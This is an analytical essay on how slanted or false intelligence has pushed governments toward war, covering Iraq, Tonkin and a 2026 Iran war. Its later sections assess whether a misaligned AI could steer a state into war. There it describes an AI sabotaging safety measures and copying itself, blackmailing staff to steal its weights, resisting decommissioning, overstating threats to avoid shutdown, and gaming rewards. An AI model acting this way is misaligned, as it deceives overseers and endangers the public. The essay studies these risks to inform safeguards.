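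Suppose that each of 100 senators would vote for war if the estimated chance of a serious threat passed that senator's threshold, and that these thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent. At an estimate of 40 percent, about 40 senators vote yes. If a slanted report raises the estimate to 55 percent, about 55 vote yes, and the president gets a majority even though his own view hasn't changed.

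According to Pillar, only six senators looked at the 2002 estimate before voting, but its conclusions reached the others through the CIA's public paper, officials' speeches and the press. The journalist Thomas Powers, debating Jervis in The New York Review of Books in 2010, argued that the administration needed a frightening estimate that would hold up long enough for Congress to authorize war. He thought the administration succeeded partly because the evidence was secret. Jervis believed that the agencies had mostly made an honest mistake, since they reached most of their conclusions before the political pressure grew. Even if Jervis is right, Powers could be right that the administration needed the estimate to get Congress's authorization.

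British officials spoke openly among themselves about the value of secrecy. In the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Fixing the Facts or Missing the Mark* (2011), Rovner quotes a press officer in the prime minister's office discussing the government's 2002 dossier on Iraq: "The more we advertise that unsupported assertions…come from intelligence, the better." Prime Minister Tony Blair then told Parliament that the intelligence, which was in fact limited and unreliable, was "extensive, detailed, and authoritative".

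Jervis says that American leaders valued Britain's support less for the troops than for its effect on opinion, above all in the United States. Bush sought a second United Nations resolution almost entirely for the sake of that support. A weak claim that helped Blair in London could therefore also make the war easier to defend to Americans.

Powell's presentation to the United Nations Security Council in February 2003 was part of this effort. Congress had already authorized force, so he was mainly addressing foreign governments and the public. At a meeting recorded in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Intelligence, Policy, and the War in Iraq*, Pillar said that a careful reader of the transcript of Powell's presentation would find no claim that Iraq was cooperating with al-Qaeda, although it seemed designed to leave that impression.

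The presentation failed with the Security Council, which never passed the second resolution. Its effect on the public is hard to separate from that of months of other speeches and news stories. But it made the agencies' errors harder to correct, because a government that has published its intelligence can't revise it without admitting a mistake. Rovner thinks this is partly why neither country's agencies seriously reconsidered when inspectors returned to Iraq and found no active weapons programs. Jervis suspects that the American analysts had concluded by the end of 2002 that war was coming whatever they wrote.

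### The Tonkin votes

In the Gulf of Tonkin case, too, it looks at first as if the decision came before the reason for it. *Presidential Decisions* (Wright and Kraemer, 1968), a government history that treats both attacks as real, describes a draft resolution that Assistant Secretary of State William Bundy sent to the White House in June 1964. His brother McGeorge, the national security adviser, wrote a memo on 10 June about whether to ask Congress for it. He expected "disagreeable questions", including what had changed to make a resolution necessary. He also thought that "in the absence of acute emergency" Congress would pass one only within the next three weeks.

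The administration let those three weeks pass. After the real attack on 2 August, Johnson sent a protest note and strengthened the patrol but did not retaliate. McNamara later explained that officials had thought the attack might be a miscalculation or a local commander acting on impulse. After the false report two days later, Johnson bombed North Vietnam and sent Congress the resolution.

The contrast between those two days is the best evidence against the sceptics. Johnson had the same advisers and the same June draft on both days, but he answered a real attack with a protest and a false report of a second attack with air strikes. The comparison isn't perfect, since a second attack would have been more serious than the first, and Johnson had already warned that he would respond. But without the false report, he would have had no second attack to answer.

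The mistranslated intercept about "two ships" contributed less to the decision to retaliate than the ships' own reports did. Wright and Kraemer place that decision at a lunch that began at 1 p.m. in Washington, hours before Admiral Sharp told the Pentagon about the intercept. By then Captain Herrick's doubts had put the strike in question, and the intercept removed those doubts. Without it, officials might have postponed or dropped the strike.

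Congress had even less chance to question the evidence. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The 1964 Gulf of Tonkin Resolution* says the House debated for forty minutes before approving the resolution 416 to 0. The Senate approved it 88 to 2 on 7 August. According to the Senate Historical Office's *Chairman J. William Fulbright and the 1964 Tonkin Gulf Resolution* (2023), the administration didn't tell members about Herrick's doubts, and 85 percent of the public supported its response in polls.

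With margins like these, a slightly more cautious report would hardly have changed the result. Changing it would have required telling Congress that the attack might not have happened. Even then, Johnson might have got his resolution later, because McGeorge Bundy wrote in his memo that he expected Congress could meet in an emergency session by November. The American patrols and South Vietnamese raids could easily have led to another clash before then.

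During the Senate debate on the Gulf of Tonkin Resolution, a colleague asked Senator J. William Fulbright, who led the resolution through the Senate, whether it would let the president use force that could lead to war. Fulbright answered that he would interpret it that way. He later wrote that Congress had authorized a war without knowing it, but the debate shows that senators knew the resolution could allow one. Fulbright and others relied on the administration's assurance that it didn't intend a larger war. The senators were wrong about both the attack and Johnson's plans, and better intelligence would have corrected only their mistake about the attack.

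The resolution didn't force Johnson to escalate either. On 10 August he told his advisers that he didn't want to escalate just because the public had liked the air strikes, though he also asked for ideas about what to do next. The sustained bombing and the first combat troops came in 1965. Because Congress had already given its permission, he didn't have to ask again when the war was less popular.

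### The war with Iran

The 2026 war supports the sceptics more strongly. Shortly before it began, the National Intelligence Council judged that neither limited air strikes nor a long campaign was likely to bring a new government to power in Iran, even if the country's current leaders were killed. Price and Jalonick (2026), in *U.S. intel assessment*, attribute this to two people familiar with the assessment. The council saw no opposition group ready to take over. The opening strikes killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and about a week later Iran's senior clerics replaced him with his son, who is reportedly more hardline.

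Officials also disputed the administration's claim of an imminent threat. Pentagon briefers told congressional staff that Iran had not planned to strike American forces in the region unless Israel attacked first, according to CNN reporting relayed in IBTimes UK's *Defense Officials Undercut 'Imminent Threat' Narrative*. President Trump had said that Iran was working on missiles that would "soon" reach the United States, but the Defense Intelligence Agency had estimated in 2025 that Iran could have a usable missile of that range by 2035 if it decided to build one.

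The administration gave several reasons for the war. Trump cited Iran's long record of links to attacks around the world, its rebuilding of nuclear sites, and talks in which he thought the Iranians kept backing away from a deal. Secretary of State Marco Rubio accepted that Iran wasn't enriching uranium at the time, but said it was trying to regain the ability. He was certain Iran was moving toward building a long-range missile, but declined to say how soon it could do so. Defense Secretary Hegseth said the war was not aimed at regime change, while Trump said he would like to see it.

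The intelligence supported some of this. A source told CNN that Iran was installing centrifuges and repairing damaged ones, though the work would take much longer than the week one American negotiator suggested. The council's assessment contradicted anyone who expected the government in Tehran to collapse, but it didn't show that a war fought for other goals would fail.

Just Security's *When Warning Loses to Permission* argues that the failure over Iran was in the president's decision-making, not in the intelligence. In early February the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, told Trump that force could quickly shatter Iran's military and might bring down its government. The CIA's director reportedly called the idea of regime change "farcical", and Rubio dismissed it in cruder terms. Trump went ahead anyway. The article calls this "permission capture", meaning sound intelligence loses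 its influence because a president prefers the people who tell him he can act.

This account is plausible but depends heavily on leaks, and officials have an obvious reason to say they warned against a war that went on for months. Trump may also have cared more about the nuclear sites than about who governed Iran. But nothing in the public accounts suggests that an alarming report from the agencies pushed him into war.

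Trump also began the war without authorization from Congress, the audience that Johnson and Bush had worked hardest to persuade. A president who doesn't ask for a vote has less use for an intelligence estimate that makes the threat look frightening.

Intelligence still affected when the war began. RUSI's *Missing Intelligence*, by two analysts at the London defense institute, says the agencies had little influence on the decision to go to war. But the CIA had accurately located Khamenei, and the paper says this discovery was decisive in the decision to strike immediately.

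### Warnings that leave minutes

A false alarm can be more dangerous than a false estimate because there may be no time for a political campaign or a second review. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), Shanahan, a retired general who worked on military AI, notes that a country planning to launch its missiles before incoming ones land may have only minutes to decide. He saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems. He worried more about AI in related intelligence systems, because leaders might not know that it had shaped the information they saw.

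In November 1979, a training scenario on the computers of the US-Canadian air defense command showed a large Soviet missile attack. Officers checked the radars and satellites directly and found nothing. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight on clouds for the launch of five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he didn't believe the United States would start a nuclear war with so few missiles.

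Like the leaders the sceptics describe, Petrov trusted his own idea of how the enemy would behave over the intelligence in front of him. That tendency can lead a president to ignore an accurate warning, but in Petrov's case it may have prevented a catastrophe.

The 1979 check worked because the radars didn't share the computers' mistake. Suppose the chance of a real attack on a given day is one in a million, and a warning system always detects a real attack but gives a false alarm one day in 10,000. When the alarm sounds, the chance of a real attack is only about 1 percent. If a second, independent system with the same error rate also gives an alarm, the chance rises to about 99 percent. But if one faulty program interprets the data for both systems, the second alarm adds no evidence, and a leader who thinks the systems are independent will put the chance of an attack at about 99 percent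 when it is still about 1 percent.

Incidents at sea can move nearly as fast, and the people deciding are often junior. The crew of the *Vincennes* shot down an airliner without consulting a president, and the false report about a Chinese ship in 2026 apparently got as far as a boarding party. In such cases nobody needs to persuade Congress or an ally. The other country's leaders may then have to decide how to respond to something that really happened.

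### When a false report matters most

Intelligence has the most influence on an undecided leader. If a slanted report raises the estimated chance of an attack from 40 to 55 percent, it changes the decision only of a president whose threshold for striking lies between those figures. A president who would strike at 20 percent would do so without the report, and one who requires 90 percent would still wait. Bush was probably well past his threshold for invading Iraq by late 2002. Johnson had shown after the first Gulf of Tonkin attack, on 2 August 1964, that he was prepared to wait, so the next report could change his decision.

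A false report is more dangerous during a sudden event, because leaders may act before anyone can correct it. Secrecy adds to the danger because fewer people can check the evidence. Thousands of people could follow the inspections in Iraq, though by then that made little difference, but very few could read the original Vietnamese of the message about "two ships". The report of Khamenei's location was also urgent, and presumably only a few people saw the evidence for it. If it had been wrong, the missiles might have landed before anyone else could check it.

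## How plausible it is that an AI would steer a state toward war

A misaligned system would have a good opportunity to slant an urgent report that few people can check, but it would slant it toward war only if doing so served its aim. Authors who take this possibility seriously mostly treat war as a means to another end, such as escaping oversight.

### What a misaligned system could gain from a war

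The most direct account of an AI starting a war is a work of fiction, Clymer's (2025) *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years*. In it, a superintelligent system called U3 secretly takes control of its developer's computers, sabotages safety measures and spreads copies of itself to rival countries. It then uses fabricated intelligence to start a conventional war between major powers, which leaves people less able to resist it. After the war, it releases engineered diseases and takes over from hidden industrial bases.

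Clymer, an AI safety researcher, describes the story as a worst nightmare, "not a prediction." U3, the AI in the story, can withstand a war because it has copies in several countries and its own factories, which a system that drafts summaries inside an intelligence agency lacks.

War could also make people more likely to lose control of AI. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) suggest three ways this could happen in wars other than those between great powers. Leaders short of time may deploy systems before anyone has made them safe. They may give those systems more access to secret data, or let them act without human approval. And in a war zone, investigators may struggle to notice a misbehaving system, trace the harm to it, or reach the machines to shut it down.

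An AI with an aim of its own would benefit from these advantages whoever started the war, so they could be a motive for starting one. Kempkey and her coauthors don't claim that an AI would do this.

States at war would also find it harder to cooperate against such a system. The discussion of *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, a LessWrong forum post, includes the point that the powers that survived a nuclear war would be more fearful and hostile. Governments in that position would probably be slow to share evidence about a dangerous model or agree to switch it off.

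Some of these advantages don't require a war. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, quotes the Pentagon's AI strategy: "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." An AI that stood to gain from hasty deployment would already have had much of it before the war with Iran began.

War might even make governments more cautious about AI. Kempkey and colleagues point out that leaders may prefer slower, more predictable systems when a failure could lose a battle or end a career. In the dispute with Anthropic, though, the Pentagon's fears about Claude led it to turn to other companies' models rather than use less AI.

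### What a war could cost it

A large AI model needs data centers, electricity and a supply of new chips. An enemy could bomb the data centers or power stations, and a war over Taiwan, where factories make most of the world's advanced chips, could cut off the chip supply. A war could therefore leave a system with a long-term aim without the means to pursue it.

A small, distant war would avoid most of that danger. A long crisis without fighting might suit such a system even better, because it would create haste and distrust without putting the data centers at risk. But a crisis can turn into a war that neither the people involved nor the system intended.

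Wars are also hard to predict. The AI Frontiers guest commentary *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) cites the First World War as an example. Many people beforehand believed railways and fast-firing artillery favored the attacker, but they favored the defender, and the result was four years of stalemate. The commentary adds that neither humans nor machines can know how AI abilities would translate into battlefield results. A system that could start a war might therefore have no reliable way to control how the war ended.

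A disaster would probably bring closer scrutiny too. The AI agents that acted against real computer systems in the summer of 2026 did far less harm than a war would. Even so, *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that campaign groups demanded a federal investigation, a House subcommittee requested a briefing from OpenAI, and a group of state attorneys general told the company to preserve its records. If investigators traced a war to a slanted model, agencies would presumably stop using it. Secrecy might delay that finding for years, as it did with the Gulf of Tonkin.

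A misaligned system would also have quieter ways to gain influence. CNAS describes "quiet power seeking", in which a model saves passwords or keeps access to outside computers for later use. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) considers a system inside an AI company that blackmails or bribes employees into giving it more privileges or smuggling out its weights. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, warn that a model could tamper with its successor's training to pass on its own aim. They think current models probably lack this ability but may gain it soon.

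These methods look better than war for most aims, though blackmail and bribery create a witness who may talk. War makes more sense for a system that no longer depends on human infrastructure, or perhaps for one that expects people to replace it soon and has little to lose.

### Lesser aims with the same effect

An AI could push a state toward war without aiming for war. For example, it might exaggerate threats to protect its own deployment. In a 2025 Anthropic experiment that CNAS describes, leading models with email access at a simulated company learned that the company might decommission them and that an executive was having an affair. The models regularly tried blackmail. Critics called the setup unrealistic, and those models are now old.

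Suppose an agency plans to switch off a warning tool next month if the region stays calm. A tool that aimed to stay in use would benefit from overstating next month's threats. It would only need to make people feel too unsafe to switch it off, but a government might go to war over the same reports.

A tool could also favor alarming findings because they lead people to use it more. CNAS recounts an experiment in which people watched a robotic arm through a camera and rewarded it for grasping objects. The arm learned to place itself between the camera and the object, which looked like grasping. CNAS warns that a model trained to write analysis could similarly learn to produce work that only looks rigorous.

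If a developer rewarded a warning tool for each alert that analysts cited, training could encourage alarm in the same way. Suppose analysts cite 30 percent of alarming alerts and 10 percent of calm ones. A tool with 20 alarming alerts in every 100 would get 14 citations (6 + 8), while one with 50 would get 20 (15 + 5). Rewarding accuracy instead would remove this incentive, but only where someone can establish what happened.

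Other aims could be too narrow or too broad. CNAS worries about systems that learn to win battles without regard for escalation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) imagines a highly capable AI that is assigned to defend computer networks and launches preemptive attacks on any system it judges potentially hostile. If one of those systems belonged to China's military, Chinese leaders could reasonably conclude that the United States had attacked.

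Aims like these seem more plausible than a plan for war, because ordinary training mistakes could produce them and the system wouldn't need to predict how a war would end. They might also push less hard, since a tool that seeks citations has no reason to keep pressing once analysts have cited it.

### Five conditions

Five conditions must hold for a misaligned system to steer a state into war by slanting intelligence. The numbers below are illustrative guesses at how likely each condition is to hold over the next ten years, given that the ones above it do.

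| Condition | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| A system has an aim that war or alarm would serve | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| An agency uses it where its output can affect a decision about force | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| The system keeps its slant consistent | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Checks miss the slant | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| The slant tips a decision | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| **All five (multiplied)** | **0.06%** | **5.8%** |

The first condition includes the lesser aims, so even the low value isn't tiny. The second is becoming easier to meet because Maven now includes advanced language models (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). *AI Decision Support Systems* (Rosen and Anderson-Samways) also notes that the Pentagon's main directive on autonomous weapons doesn't cover tools that analyze intelligence or rank options for a commander. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite that directive.

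Slanted analysis is most likely to get past the checks when it leaves information out, and it can tip a decision only if the leader is undecided.

The high total is 96 times the low one, although no single high value is more than four times its low counterpart. Because the values are multiplied, two people who differ by a factor of 2.5 on every condition will differ by a factor of almost 100 in their totals. The first and last conditions contribute most to the gap, together accounting for a factor of 12, so better evidence about what aims models have and how often intelligence changes a leader's decision would narrow the range most.

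Multiplying can also mislead when the conditions share a cause. Suppose AI is equally likely to stay fairly weak, in which case all the low values apply, or to become very strong, in which case all the high values apply. The overall chance is the average of 0.06 percent and 5.8 percent, or 2.9 percent. Averaging the two values for each condition and then multiplying gives only 1.0 percent (0.4 × 0.45 × 0.65 × 0.35 × 0.25), which is too low because strong AI makes every condition more likely at once.

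Meeting some of the conditions makes others less likely to hold. A consistent slant is easier to detect with a statistical test than an erratic one, and a slant large enough to change a president's mind is easier to notice than a small one. Combining the high values of 0.8 for consistency and 0.5 for escaping the checks may therefore overstate the overall probability.

The total also depends on how many opportunities the system gets. If the 0.1 chance of tipping a decision applies to each of ten independent crises, the chance of tipping at least one is 65 percent. That alone would raise the low total from 0.06 to 0.39 percent. The table also leaves out other routes to war, such as an AI agent that breaks into a foreign military network.

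Kempkey and colleagues, who faced similar problems, warn that treating their pathways as independent can understate the total when the pathways reinforce each other, and can count a cause twice when they share it. They give no numbers for loss of control over AI, to avoid "false precision". False precision is a fair objection to this table too, and the 5.8 percent figure is not reliable enough to quote as a forecast.

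### Unintended error and slant

An unintended error doesn't require the system to have an aim, and a single hallucination doesn't have to be consistent with anything. With the same values for the other three conditions, the chance that such an error leads a state into war is 0.6 percent at the low end (0.3 × 0.2 × 0.1) and 12 percent at the high end (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4). These are ten times and about twice the corresponding estimates for deliberate steering. The estimate for a built-in bias is much the same as for an error, since a bias is consistent without any effort by the system.

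This comparison probably overstates the danger of error relative to deliberate slant. An AI that slanted its reports deliberately could focus on the ones that matter and avoid the ones people check carefully, while most hallucinations occur in reports unrelated to war. But errors happen every day, and the false report about the Chinese ship nearly led to a boarding. Nobody has documented a deliberate slant getting nearly that far.

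Unintended errors can also reinforce themselves. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026), an essay for the National Defense University, describes how an AI system ranks and frames information before a commander sees it, then processes data on the results of the commander's action. Suppose a tool wrongly labels a warehouse as a missile depot. After the strike, the same tool could count the wreckage as destroyed missiles, and the commander would have more reason to trust its next target. Annett and Giordano note that checking the tool against the real world takes up some of the time the tool was supposed to save, so people in a hurry are tempted to skip the check.

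### Whether the deliberate scenario is a distraction

Some writers think it is a mistake to focus so much on AI with its own aims. AI Frontiers argues that the fear of AI launching nuclear weapons diverts research and grants from the more realistic dangers of arms racing, miscalculation and weapons that shorten the time leaders have to decide. It says no government will let a machine decide on a launch, because politicians trust their own judgment too much. Militaries also have little need for AI to find nuclear targets, which are usually large and chosen in advance.

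This argument is convincing about launch decisions but much less so about intelligence. A president who would never let an AI decide on war may still read an assessment that an AI helped write. According to the commentary itself, fakes have already misled heads of state, including leaders of nuclear powers.

A May 2025 report from RAND, a research institute, also gives reason for doubt. It found "no plausible way" for AI to overcome existing constraints and cause human extinction through nuclear war, as quoted by The Sociable. But that finding is about extinction, and a war could kill millions of people without coming close to that.

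Salvaggio (2026), in *America's First War in Age of LLMs Exposes Myth of AI Alignment*, argues that a language model can contribute to a war without lying or firing a weapon, because its smooth, abstract prose makes violence feel reasonable. Salvaggio borrows George Orwell's example of officials who called the bombing of villages "pacification". A model that wrote that way in an intelligence summary would slant it without stating anything false. The evidence for Salvaggio's claim is thin, since it comes mostly from twentieth-century critics and a few exchanges with chatbots. The experiments with opinionated writing assistants make the claim somewhat more believable.

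Defense One also considers worse human judgment the real danger, and found little evidence that the Pentagon monitors how AI affects the people who use it. A former senior military official suggested that the rush to deploy the tools might be the reason. Without such monitoring, the Pentagon would struggle to notice a change in its analysts' judgment, whatever caused it.

### Whether the danger will grow

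CNAS argues that misalignment differs from ordinary unreliability because better technology can make it worse. If a targeting system has learned to look for the wrong things, a more capable version will be better at finding them. There is also pressure to give more capable models wider access, since an analysis tool is more useful when it can read more. Greater capability could make several of the five conditions more likely at once.

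CNAS also thinks misalignment may be more likely in national security work than elsewhere. Conflict produces situations that weren't in a model's training, and enemies try to disrupt the model. Developers usually train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, while intelligence and military work can require secrecy, deception and force. CNAS's most speculative reason is that stories about military AI turning on its operators could influence models trained on them. CNAS doesn't claim that an AI would want a war. It worries most about models that could copy themselves to outside computers or help build their successors, because people might be unable to undo either.

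AI could also make war more likely even when it does what its users want. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn that rapid advances in AI could upset the balance of power and raise the odds of great-power conflict.

In the best recent survey of expert opinion, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues questioned 111 American national security practitioners between April and July 2026. Most had worked in government.

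| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Chance that AI operates outside human control within ten years | Median 33%; the middle half of answers ran from 15% to 75% |
| Chance of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills over 10 million people before 2050 | 26% of respondents said at least 10%; most said less |
| AI's effect on the risk of US–China escalation | 54% said it would increase the risk, 7% that it would reduce it |
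| Top AI risks to nuclear weapons systems (42 respondents) | 62% put faulty or ambiguous AI advice in their top three, and 62% automation bias |

In the nuclear section, respondents mainly feared bad machine advice and people trusting it too much, not sabotage. That supports the writers who worry more about present failures. But respondents also expected AI to change quickly, with a median forecast of 2032 for AI with human-level ability in every field. They split 39 percent to 39 percent on whether reliable warning signs would come first.

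The 33 percent figure can't be used in the first row of the table of conditions, because an agent that escaped from a test could count as operating outside human control without having any interest in war. The researchers also recruited people through professional networks, so the sample may overrepresent those who already worry about AI. The published findings contain no estimate of the chance that an AI would deliberately steer a state toward war.

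People who disagree about the deliberate scenario can still agree on many precautions. For instance, a second translation can reveal a slant whether or not it is deliberate. They would disagree more about a test that CNAS recommends, in which a team plays a model working against its operators, with the access the model would have, and looks for ways past the safeguards.

An intelligence agency could adapt this by having the team slant 40 summaries and mix them into ordinary work. If reviewers missed 15 of them, the chance of a slanted summary escaping that check would be about 0.38. This measurement would replace one guess in the table, though a future model might be better at slanting summaries than the team.
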